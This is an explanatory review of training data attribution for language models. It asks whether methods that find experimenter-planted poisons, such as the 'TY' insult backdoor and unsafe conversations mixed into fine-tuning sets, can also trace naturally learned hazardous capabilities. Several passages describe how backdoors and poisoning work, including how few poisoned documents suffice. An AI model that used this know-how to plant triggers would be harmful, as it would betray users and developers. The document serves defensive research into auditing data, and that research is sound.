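# Whether success at finding planted poisons predicts success at attributing natural hazardous capabilities

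## Training data attribution and the use of planted poisons to test it

Training data attribution scores training examples by how responsible each is for something a machine-learning model does. A language model learns first from an enormous general corpus of text, mostly web pages, in a phase called pretraining, and then from a smaller, more deliberately chosen set in fine-tuning. An attribution method takes one of the model's outputs as a query and ranks the training documents by how much each contributed to it. The output might be a person's birthplace, an insult to a user or an explanation of how to culture a bacterium. Developers use the rankings to choose training data, to find mislabelled examples and to trace unwanted behaviour to text they can then delete or rewrite.

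Safety researchers particularly want to trace hazardous capabilities, meaning knowledge or skills that could help someone cause serious harm, to the training data that produced them. They usually measure these capabilities by proxy, for example with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Such capabilities are normally natural, meaning that the model learned them from textbooks, journal articles and forum posts that nobody inserted for that purpose. Tests of attribution methods often rely instead on planted poisons, which are training examples that an experimenter inserts to cause a chosen behaviour. Because the experimenter knows which documents caused the behaviour, they can count how many of them a method finds. It is unclear how well success on these tests predicts success at attributing natural hazardous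 capabilities.

### Influence and support

"Responsible" can mean either that a training example influenced the model or that a document supports a fact. An example's influence is the change in the model's behaviour that would result from removing the example from training or changing its weight. A document supports a fact if it states or entails the fact, whether or not the model learned the fact there.

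A training sentence can state a fact clearly and still have almost no effect on the model's answer. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned the language model MT5-base on Wikipedia sentences that state facts. The model's pretraining text already included all of Wikipedia. Suppose one of the fine-tuning sentences says that Munich is in Germany, a fact that also appeared on many other pages in the pretraining text. Fine-tuning on that sentence changes almost nothing, because the model's error on the question was already near zero. The model would still answer "Germany" without the sentence. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. It was not rare, since the model had the right answer among its top three guesses for 24.3 per cent of their queries before any fine-tuning.

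The gap opens in the other direction too. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages of a pretraining corpus for the ones that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers. When they asked about one man's native language, the top passage said that he came from Amsterdam. That doesn't state that he spoke Dutch, but it pushes a model towards saying so. (Readers who go to the paper should know that Chang and colleagues use the word "attribution" for support alone, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

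Documents that support a model's claim are useful for checking it against a source. Anyone trying to remove a capability needs to find the documents that influenced the model instead, because deleting a supporting document achieves nothing if the model learned the material elsewhere.

### The influence function

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang took the standard estimate of influence from 1970s robust statistics and applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method uses calculus, instead of a second training run, to estimate how the model's parameters would have differed if one training example had counted slightly more.

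Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$, a number that falls as the model gives the correct text more probability. Training finds parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Now add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on $z$. The minimum shifts, and the parameters follow it at the rate

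$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The chain rule turns that movement into a change in the loss on a query $q$. Removing $z$ altogether amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted rise in the query's loss after removal is $1/n$ times the influence score

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

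The rightmost factor is the training gradient. It lists how fast the loss on $z$ changes with each parameter, and so describes how training on $z$ changes the model. The leftmost factor is the query gradient, the same list for the behaviour under investigation. If the two gradients point in the same direction, a training step on $z$ also strengthens the behaviour.

The inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, sits between the two gradients. The Hessian measures curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move from their current values. One more example barely shifts a parameter where the curvature is steep, because the rest of the training data constrains it, but can shift it much further where the loss is flat. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the query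 gradient is (1, 1). Document A has gradient (2, 0) and document B has gradient (0, 0.5). A plain dot product with the query gradient gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5. Dividing each component by its curvature first gives A 0.2 and B 5, so B now ranks above A.

The sign of the score varies between papers. Zhu and Cangelosi keep the minus from the derivation, so a negative score marks a helpful example. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), reverse the sign, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. The formula above follows this second convention.

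Applying this to a language model raises two problems. First, the Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter model has about $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Second, the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model trained to its minimum, and large networks satisfy neither condition. Practitioners work around the second problem by replacing $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and by adding a small constant to its diagonal (called damping) so that an inverse exists. The resulting score approximates a quantity that is itself an approximation, and Zhu and Cangelosi cite work that found discrepancies between influence estimates for neural networks and the results of retraining without the example.

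### The methods in use

Most attribution methods can be described by how they handle the Hessian and how much of the training run they examine. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write many of them in a common notation in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. In the table below, a gradient-based method is one that compares the parameter update a training example would cause with the update that would strengthen the behaviour in question.

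| Method | How it scores a training document |
|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | Dot product of the query gradient and the document's gradient, with no Hessian |
| Grad-Cos (also Grad-Sim) | The same product divided by the lengths of both gradients, so that a document can't win on gradient size alone |
| TracIn | Gradient dot products summed over checkpoints saved during training |
| LESS | Gradient similarity to a small set of examples of the target task, after rescaling by the optimizer's running statistics |
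| TRAK | Random projection of each gradient to a few thousand numbers, with the correlations among projected gradients standing in for the Hessian |
| EK-FAC | The full influence formula, with the curvature of each layer approximated by a product of two much smaller matrices and corrected eigenvalues |
| TrackStar | Projected and curvature-corrected gradients, all scaled to length one, with less weight on components that every query of the task shares |
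| SOURCE | Approximate differentiation through training, cut into a few segments with gradients and curvature held constant in each |
| MAGIC | Exact differentiation through the whole training run, with respect to a weight on each example |
| Representation similarity (RepSim) | Cosine between the model's internal activations on the document and on the query, with no gradients at all |

In *Bergson*, the paper for an open-source library that implements several of these methods, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) recommend using whichever method comes closest to MAGIC's exact differentiation within the user's budget. But MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from the training run itself. If a developer has published only the final weights, as with Llama and Qwen, outside investigators can apply these two methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves. Yet one would look for the origin of a natural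 hazardous capability in pretraining, since Chang and colleagues point to considerable evidence that much of a language model's knowledge comes from there.

### Keyword search as a rival

A much older tool does the same job without any model. BM25 is the keyword-search formula that search engines have used for decades. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In one common form, the score of document $D$ for query $Q$ is

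$$\text{BM25}(D,Q)=\sum_{w\in Q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_w\,(k_1+1)}{f_w+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\bar{d}}\right)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $n_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, $f_w$ the number of times $w$ occurs in $D$, $|D|$ the length of $D$ and $\bar{d}$ the average document length. The logarithm is the rarity weight. The fraction increases each time $w$ is repeated in $D$, but by less each time, and $b$ controls the size of the penalty for long documents. Yu and colleagues set $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$, which are common values.

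Suppose the query is "city Zamenhof born" and the collection has 1,000 documents of equal length. The word "city" occurs in 300 documents, "born" in 200 and "Zamenhof" in 2, which gives rarity weights of 1.20, 1.61 and 5.99. Document A, a page of local history, contains "city" four times and "born" three times. Document B contains "Zamenhof" once and neither of the other words. With these settings the repetition factor is 1 for a single occurrence, 1.67 for three and 1.82 for four. Document A therefore scores $1.20\times1.82+1.61\times1.67\approx4.87$, while document B scores 5.99 because one occurrence of the rare name outweighs seven occurrences of the common words.

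Document B may be a page about a Zamenhof Street that doesn't mention anyone's birth. It would be a lexical distractor, a document that looks like the query but contains nothing that supports the answer, and BM25 can't distinguish it from a document that does support the answer. The BM25 score also doesn't depend on what the model learned, or even on whether there is a model, which makes BM25 a useful control. If keyword search finds the planted documents, then finding them doesn't by itself show that a method measures influence. Planted text often contains the kind of word that decides a BM25 ranking, such as an invented name or a fixed trigger phrase. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution on language models, lists both BM25 and representation similarity as "non-attribution baselines" for this kind of comparison.

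### How researchers score a method

Several measures require an answer key, which is a list of the documents that a perfect method would rank first. Suppose an experimenter hides 20 poisons among 10,000 documents, and a method's top ten contains 8 of them. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten that is correct, here 0.8. Recall at 10 is the share of all the poisons that appear in the top ten, here 8 out of 20, or 0.4. Even a perfect method would have a recall at 10 of only 0.5, because the top ten can hold only half of the 20 poisons. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the cutoff equal to the number of true documents, which makes precision and recall equal. Chang and colleagues define recall@10 differently, as the share of facts for which at least one supporting passage appears in the top ten. This is a more lenient standard, and numbers from the two papers are not comparable.

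Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over queries, of one divided by the position of the first correct document. If the first correct documents for three queries are at positions 1, 2 and 10, the result is $(1+0.5+0.1)/3\approx0.53$. The metric suits someone who wants one good source, but it is a poor guide to removing all of them, because a method can score a perfect 1 while missing every correct document except the top one for each query.

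The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no cutoff. It is calculated by plotting precision against recall at each step down the ranking and measuring the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores roughly the share of true documents in the pool, so chance level is 0.002 for 20 poisons in 10,000 documents. Jiao and colleagues mix fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, which puts chance just below 0.01. A score of 0.3 on that test is far from perfect but about thirty times chance.

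Other measures check predictions against retrained models instead of the key. For the linear datamodeling score, researchers train many copies of a model on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict how the resulting model will behave on the query. They then compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour across subsets. Quirke and colleagues used 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small model by present standards.

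The removal-and-retrain test is more direct. It deletes the top-ranked examples, retrains the model and measures how far the behaviour falls, preferably against a control run that deletes the same number of examples at random. It needs only a few training runs and measures what a developer would want to know. But it judges the deleted examples as a group, whereas gradient-based estimates work one example at a time and, as Quirke and colleagues note, assume that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of the separate effects. That assumption can fail, for example when two documents teach the same fact equally well. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has an influence near zero, but removing both stops the model from learning the fact.

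When even one extra training run would take too much compute, Chang and colleagues use a "tail-patch". They train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and record how much the probability of the answer rises. This measures the effect of training on the passage once more at the end, which may have little relation to the effect of leaving it out of training entirely if the model already knows the fact well.

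### Why experimenters plant

Natural corpora contain no record of which passages a model learned from. Yu and colleagues give the example of Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw, which dozens of differently worded articles may state, alongside other articles about where other people were born. For simple facts, a second model can provide a partial substitute for this record by judging which passages entail the fact. Chang and colleagues did this and checked the judgements by hand, finding a false positive rate of 13 per cent and a false negative rate of 11 per cent. Even perfect judgements would show only which passages support the fact, not which ones influenced the model. For a capability such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, it is hard to say what the second model should look for, because a skill isn't a statement that a passage can entail.

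The ideal substitute would be to retrain without each document in turn and see what changes. For the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched, that would take 365 million pretraining runs, and they call retraining tests intractable at that scale. The Shapley value, a theoretically exact way to divide credit that comes from game theory, requires even more: a run for every possible subset of the data, or about $10^{90}$ runs for just 300 documents. The effect of one document is also easy to lose in the random variation between training runs. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) says that researchers therefore fall back on judging the scores by how useful they are in tasks such as tracing facts or selecting data.

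Planting removes both obstacles. In a method that Akyürek and colleagues call novel fact injection, the experimenter finds facts that the pretrained model hasn't learned, writes training examples that state them, fine-tunes the model until it has learned them, and labels those examples as the true sources. The fine-tuning set is also small enough to make retraining feasible. Akyürek and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a fact counts as already learned if the model gives the right answer with 10 per cent probability, and that a model can infer an unlabelled fact from a related one, as when it learns that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. Using invented people, places and functions avoids most of these problems, because the pretraining corpus cannot have mentioned them. Similarly, for poisons that teach a behaviour, the experimenter checks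 that the model trained with them shows the behaviour and that a model trained without them shows it less or not at all.

Planted facts make a clean test because influence and support must coincide. The only documents that state an invented fact are also the only ones, at least as a group, that the model could have learned it from. In natural text the two diverge, as they did with the Munich sentence, so a method that tracks only support would pass the planted test and could fail the natural one.

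### Three meanings of "predict"

One version of the question is whether the methods that find the most planted poisons are also the best at attributing natural hazardous capabilities. For example, if EK-FAC finds more planted documents than TRAK does, will it also be better at tracing a model's knowledge of virology? A developer choosing between tools needs to know only whether the ranking carries over. Testing this would require running several methods on both kinds of case and comparing the two rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that the choice of method can be abused, since a person acting in bad faith could pick the method whose results support their claim, even if other methods give negative results.

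The question can also be whether accuracy carries over, so that a method that recovers 90 per cent of the planted poisons should be expected to recover a similar share of the text behind a natural capability. The methods could rank the same in both settings even if every one did ten times worse on natural capabilities. Accuracy is also hard to compare, because measuring recall requires a known set of responsible texts, which natural capabilities lack. Retraining is the only measure available in both settings, so a planted test that reports only precision and recall cannot be compared directly with a natural result.

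Prediction can also mean forecasting whether a method works at all on the natural case. A low standard is that deleting the top-ranked documents weakens the hazardous capability more than deleting the same number at random. A higher standard, and the one that matters to a developer with a budget, is that it weakens the capability more than deleting the documents a keyword search or topic filter would pick. Neither of the other two kinds of prediction settles whether a method meets these standards. Methods can rank in the same order on natural text as on poisons and all fail, and a method with middling results on poisons may work on natural text. Failure can also have a cause outside the method. If thousands of interchangeable pages teach the same piece of microbiology, deleting the hundred most influential ones leaves the capability in place even if the ranking was entirely correct.

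## How well attribution methods find planted poisons

Other training data rarely teaches the behaviour that a planted poison causes, so a good ranking could put the whole cause at the top. Poisons also tend to contain odd wording and to produce behaviour that the model would otherwise never show. These features should make poisons easier to find than the sources of a natural capability. Even so, several well-known attribution methods do no better than chance on some poisons, and a method that finds nearly every poison of one kind can miss most poisons of another.

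### What a planted poison is like

Many poisons contain a trigger, a fixed string that switches the behaviour on. A model trained on them has a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until the trigger appears in a prompt. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put "TY" in front of ordinary instructions and inserted "You are stupid!" into the answers. Anyone who knew the trigger could find these poisons by searching the text for it.

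Poisons can be less conspicuous than this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary-looking text can serve as a trigger, and that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. Text can also do harm without a trigger. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* found that fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety without looking harmful.

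It takes few poisons to create a simple backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poison was ordinary text followed by a trigger and gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded output. With 250 poisons the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 no attack succeeded. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisons made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens.

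In their other experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the share of the training data they made up. One experiment used a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

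These numbers make attribution easier in one respect, because a method doesn't have to find every poison. If it found 150 of the 250 and a developer deleted them, the remaining 100 would probably be too few to create the backdoor, so a recall of 0.6 would be enough. But the influence of any single poison is probably close to zero, since 249 presumably work about as well as 250.

Souly and colleagues found the near-constant count of poisoned documents for simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more. Overall damage to a model seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the share of poisoned text. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do and didn't measure backdoor success.

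Planted behaviour is also often unmistakable. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on clean data, none produced the insult after "TY". With the poisons included, the models produced it for 99.2 to 99.5 per cent of test prompts. The rate for planted false facts rose from 0 to between 78 and 87 per cent. Changes that large leave little doubt that the planted examples, as a group, caused the behaviour.

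### RepT and the gradient-based methods

Li and colleagues ran these experiments to test their own method, RepT (representation gradient tracing). RepT first records the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole instruction and is about to answer. It then computes a gradient at the first token of the response, with respect to the activations rather than the parameters, which the methods in the earlier table use. This gradient describes how the activations would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the activations and the gradient into one signature per example and ranks training examples by the cosine between their signature and the query's. It takes both from a single layer, the one whose activations are least similar to those of the layer before, or the last layer if there is no clear minimum.

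Li and colleagues fine-tuned the three models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For the backdoor test, they sampled 5,000 examples from Alpaca-cleaned, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, and poisoned 250 of them (5 per cent). For a second test, they mixed 250 harmful requests with compliant answers into 4,750 Alpaca examples. For a third, they added 100 false answers to 900 Alpaca examples. In one version, the false answers replaced silver with "Na", the symbol for sodium, and in the other they replaced Canada with Korea.

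The methods compared with RepT included plain influence functions, TracIn, LESS and a variant of TracIn that normalises each gradient. DataInf simplifies inverting the Hessian so that it takes little compute. RapidIn and LoGra compress the gradients in different ways. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Harmful answers | "TY" backdoor | Silver → Na | Canada → Korea |
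|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Influence functions | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| DataInf | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| TracIn | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| RapidIn | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| LESS | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LoGra | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

On the backdoor, every gradient-based competitor performs at or near chance, while over 99 per cent of RepT's top 250 are poisons. Li and colleagues explain the failures by the similarity between clean and poisoned examples. A poisoned example is an ordinary Alpaca exchange with two letters and a short insult added, so a gradient averaged over the whole response mostly reflects the ordinary text. The harmful examples differ from Alpaca in subject and style throughout, which makes them much easier for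 LESS to detect. Between 90 and 98 per cent of its top ten are correct, but its top 250 contain only 60 to 73 of the 250 harmful examples.

Of the seven competitors, LESS is the best on harmful answers but the second worst on the silver error. LoGra is the best on the silver error, though it is at chance on the backdoor. A developer who chose among the seven by their scores on harmful data would therefore have picked a poor tool for tracing a false fact.

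Response length may explain part of the reversal. Li and colleagues found that short responses tend to have large gradients, which inflates their scores in methods that use a plain dot product. The false answers they show are single sentences, shorter than many Alpaca answers, so a bias towards short responses could help a method find them regardless of their content. Normalising TracIn's gradients raises its score on harmful answers and lowers it on both false facts, which fits this explanation, but Li and colleagues did not test it directly.

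RepT may have succeeded by detecting the trigger, which is useful but doesn't measure influence. A model that has learned to insult users after "TY" has to represent somehow that "TY" was in the prompt, and its activations at the end of the prompt are a natural place to look. Li and colleagues scored every method against the answer key and did not retrain any model without the examples RepT had found. Their results for LESS, one of the baselines, are also inconsistent. On harmful data with Llama-2-7B, its precision at 100 is 0.425 in the main results but 0.851 in a separate efficiency comparison, for what appears to be the same task.

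The experiment had no keyword baseline, so it is unclear how much of RepT's perfect score a simple search would match. An exact search for "TY" would probably return the 250 poisons and little else, but it requires knowing which part of the prompt is the trigger. BM25 doesn't require this, but it could do very well or quite badly depending on the prompt. If "TY" occurs in 250 of 5,000 documents, its rarity weight is about 3.0, whereas a word that occurs in only five documents has a weight of 6.8. If the query is "TY" followed by a question about orchids, the clean examples about orchids could therefore rank above all the poisons. Including the model's answer in the query would help, because "stupid" would add roughly another 3.0 to each poison's score if it is as rare as "TY".

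Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only behaviours caused by a discrete set of examples. They say that subtler effects, such as a bias that builds up from countless data points, need further investigation. A natural capability learned from thousands of pages would pose the same difficulty.

### Unsafe conversations among harmless ones

The toxicity-filtering task in DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, has a much smaller share of poison. They mixed unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, using 97 from ToxicChat (real conversations between users and a chatbot), 66 from XSTest-response, or 70 from JailbreakBench. They fine-tuned three models on each mixture and ranked the training examples by their average score against 10 or 30 held-out examples from the same unsafe dataset. In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 safe look-alikes, such as a harmful request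 followed by a refusal.

On Llama-3.1-8B without look-alikes, representation similarity reached an average AUPRC of 0.989 over the three datasets, compared with 0.627 for LESS. With look-alikes, it fell to 0.585. The look-alikes enlarged the training set by only about one per cent, so much of the original score must have come from recognising the subject or style of an unsafe conversation, which a refusal shares. WildGuard, an existing language model trained to classify unsafe content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. It reads each conversation and judges the answer without using the fine-tuned model. Other classifiers did much worse, with OpenAI's moderation service scoring 0.269 even without look-alikes.

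These averages hide large differences between the datasets. The next table shows some of them for the smallest and largest models.

| Method | Pythia-1b: ToxicChat | Pythia-1b: JailbreakBench | Pythia-1b: JailbreakBench with look-alikes | Llama-3.1-8B: ToxicChat | Llama-3.1-8B: JailbreakBench | Llama-3.1-8B: JailbreakBench with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.084 | 0.999 | 0.396 | 0.470 | 0.274 | 0.085 |
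| Grad-Cos | 0.106 | 1.000 | 0.434 | 0.280 | 0.820 | 0.401 |
| LESS | 0.388 | 1.000 | 0.484 | 0.499 | 0.767 | 0.114 |
| EK-FAC | 0.216 | 1.000 | 0.373 | not run | not run | not run |
| Representation similarity | 0.374 | 0.986 | 0.578 | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.514 |
| WildGuard (same for both models) | 0.560 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.560 | 0.989 | 0.972 |

On Pythia-1b, every gradient-based method scores almost perfectly on JailbreakBench, but most score between about 0.1 and 0.2 on ToxicChat. Jiao and colleagues suggest that JailbreakBench is easy because its text is highly structured. On the larger model, however, Grad-Dot does better on ToxicChat than on JailbreakBench. Success on one planted set is therefore a poor predictor of success on another, even with the same method, model and harmless data.

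Some of the variation is probably noise. Grad-Cos on Pythia-1b improved from 0.106 to 0.362 on ToxicChat when Jiao and colleagues added look-alikes, even though look-alikes should make the task harder. But noise is unlikely to explain a gap like that between 0.1 and 1.0, which appears with several methods and on both 1-billion-parameter models.

Jiao and colleagues did not run BM25 on this task. A refusal repeats much of the request's vocabulary, so BM25 would probably have had trouble telling the look-alikes from the poisons, as representation similarity did.

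*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposed attribution as a replacement for moderation classifiers, which are costly to train and recognise only a fixed list of harms. A later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, offers an explanation of why attribution struggles. An unsafe text contains a few words that make it unsafe and many neutral ones, such as "the" or the words of a harmless fact, that it needs to be fluent. When a method averages over the whole text, the neutral words blur the signal. The proposed remedy reduces their contribution to both the training examples and the query before comparing them. According to the paper, this makes attribution better than the leading classifiers at filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias.

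That would reverse the usual order, since tools that only read the text have done well on planted data elsewhere. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test that mixed harmless data with fine-tuning examples known to cause broad misbehaviour. A language model judge was best at picking out the planted examples, followed by a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations.

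### The choice of query

DATE-LM's queries are held-out examples from the same dataset as the poisons, so a method can succeed by matching the style of that dataset, even if it has no information about what caused the model's behaviour. An investigator who catches a model misbehaving normally starts with the model's own answer and has no samples from the source of the problem.

Jiao and colleagues tried this more realistic query on Pythia-1b, replacing the held-out examples with the model's most harmful answers. On JailbreakBench, the scores of all five gradient-based methods fell from nearly 1.0 to between 0.002 and 0.007, no better than a random ranking. XSTest-response scores also fell to chance. ToxicChat scores were mostly around 0.1, roughly where Grad-Cos had been before, though LESS dropped from 0.388 to 0.097. Jiao and colleagues used held-out examples in the main benchmark because,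 they say, a model's responses add noise to the gradients, and because they wanted to test every method on the same queries. Using the same queries is sensible for comparing methods, but the main scores overstate how well someone could trace a harmful answer from the answer alone.

### Finding poisons and changing the model

A high score against the answer key doesn't guarantee that deleting the top-ranked examples will make the model safer. Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 highest-ranked examples from the version without look-alikes, retrained the model, and had GPT-4o grade its answers to harmful requests. Their main measure was the share of answers that got the worst of five grades.

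With Pythia-1b and JailbreakBench, LESS ranked the training data perfectly, so all 30 deleted examples were unsafe. The share of worst-grade answers rose from 38.7 to 42.0 per cent after the deletion. On Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.980 for the same dataset, and deleting its top 30 examples raised the share from 60 to 74 per cent.

Part of the reason is that these poisons cause only a little of the behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B gave worst-grade answers to 56 per cent of the JailbreakBench requests after fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone, and adding the 70 unsafe examples raised this by just four percentage points. Most of the behaviour therefore comes from something other than the examples that the answer key marks as unsafe. With the "TY" backdoor, by contrast, the poisons raised the rate from zero to 99 per cent. Even a perfect selection of 30 examples also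 left 40 of the 70 unsafe ones in the training set.

The test is also small. The published percentages are consistent with 30 prompts per dataset (10 for XSTest-response), each answered five times, so a four-point change is about six answers out of 150. Averaging over the five answers does not reduce variation between training runs, and no control run deleted 30 examples at random.

Deleting the examples LESS selected nevertheless produced a lower share of worst-grade answers than deleting those selected by representation similarity, WildGuard or GradSafe, a detector that compares gradients with those of known unsafe text. This held in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, which is unlikely to be due to chance even with so few prompts. Compared with no deletion, the share fell in eight of the nine cases for LESS and in five for WildGuard, although WildGuard had the higher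 average AUPRC on every model. On ToxicChat with Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity found the poisons almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 0.989 compared with 0.499 for LESS. But deleting LESS's selections cut the share of worst-grade answers from 40.7 to 22.7 per cent, while deleting those of representation similarity cut it to 29.3 per cent.

Most likely, LESS picks out examples with a large effect on the model, whether or not the key lists them, while WildGuard picks out examples that look unsafe to a reader. If so, ranking methods by how many poisons they find can place the more useful method lower. *Concept Influence* also checked its results by filtering and retraining, using four fine-tuning sets that make a model misbehave. Its own method, also called Concept Influence, did best on all four, and approximations that need less compute performed about as well as influence functions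 in many settings.

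## Keyword search against gradient methods in tracing facts

Few of the experiments with poisons included BM25, so they don't show how much of a method's success depends on looking inside the model. Researchers have compared BM25 with gradient methods several times on factual knowledge. In these benchmarks, the query is a short statement, such as "Kenneth Leighton plays piano", and the answer key usually lists the training sentences that support it. Some of these benchmarks plant invented or false facts, but none contains a trigger, an unsafe conversation or a hazardous capability. Facts also suit keyword search unusually well, because most contain a name and BM25 gives rare words the most weight.

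### The T-REx benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues used T-REx, a collection of sentences from Wikipedia summaries labeled with the facts they express, to build the first quantitative benchmark for tracing facts. They made about 1.56 million training examples by blanking out the subject or object of a fact, then fine-tuned MT5-base to fill the gaps. The queries state the same facts in fixed templates, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", and every T-REx sentence that expresses the query's fact counts as a correct result. For their main results, they kept only queries that the model failed before fine-tuning and answered correctly afterwards, so that the T-REx sentences were a plausible source of the answers.

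They compared BM25 with TracIn and with representation similarity. Computing gradients for every training example would have taken too long, so for each query they scored a shortlist of all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 other random examples. Using a shortlist can only raise the scores of TracIn and representation similarity, since it includes all the correct sentences and omits most of the wrong ones. It doesn't raise BM25's score, because BM25's top results were all on the list.

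| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 |
| TracIn, checkpoints from fine-tuning | 0.486 | 0.560 |
| TracIn, checkpoints from pretraining | 0.624 | 0.575 |
| Representation similarity, fine-tuned model | 0.643 | 0.579 |
| Representation similarity, pretrained model | 0.606 | 0.549 |
| TracIn and representation similarity added together, pretrained model | 0.677 | 0.616 |

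BM25 still ranked the first correct sentence higher than any rival. Its lead in recall was much smaller, and the combined score was slightly better on that measure. Akyürek and colleagues had tuned the rivals extensively, choosing the best layers and rescaling the gradients, but ran BM25 with its default settings.

TracIn did worse with checkpoints from fine-tuning, when the model learned to answer these queries, than with checkpoints from pretraining. If TracIn measured where the model learned a fact, we would expect it to do better with the fine-tuning checkpoints. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that saturation, as with the Munich sentence, left little gradient to compare.

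Both model-based methods also seem to have relied heavily on matching words. They performed best using only the embedding layer, the lowest layer of the model, which turns each word into a list of numbers. Akyürek and colleagues infer that much of representation similarity's success comes from shared wording, though they point out that gradients at this layer also carry information from the layers above. TracIn's mistakes can also look like word matching. For "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", its top three results were about Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray and a church on Leighton Road in Ipswich. The keyword search, BM25, avoided these distractors, and its top three results all came from a sentence about the composer's piano music.

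Akyürek and colleagues then made a synthetic version of the benchmark to remove saturation and reduce word overlap. They invented 5,000 numbered entities, gave each four names (such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV"), connected them at random and worded each relation in two ways. Mean reciprocal rank rose to 1.00 for TracIn and 0.996 for representation similarity, compared with 0.877 for BM25. Of the top ten results, 99.5 per cent were correct for TracIn and 52.0 per cent for BM25. TracIn's figures are upper limits because of the shortlist, so the real gap may be smaller.

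TracIn beat keyword search on the invented facts but lost to it on Wikipedia sentences, so a test on the invented facts alone would have predicted the wrong winner. The synthetic version changed two things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the reversal. Word overlap does matter. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall on the T-REx benchmark drop sharply after an automatic paraphraser rewords the queries.

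### TrackStar and a whole pretraining corpus

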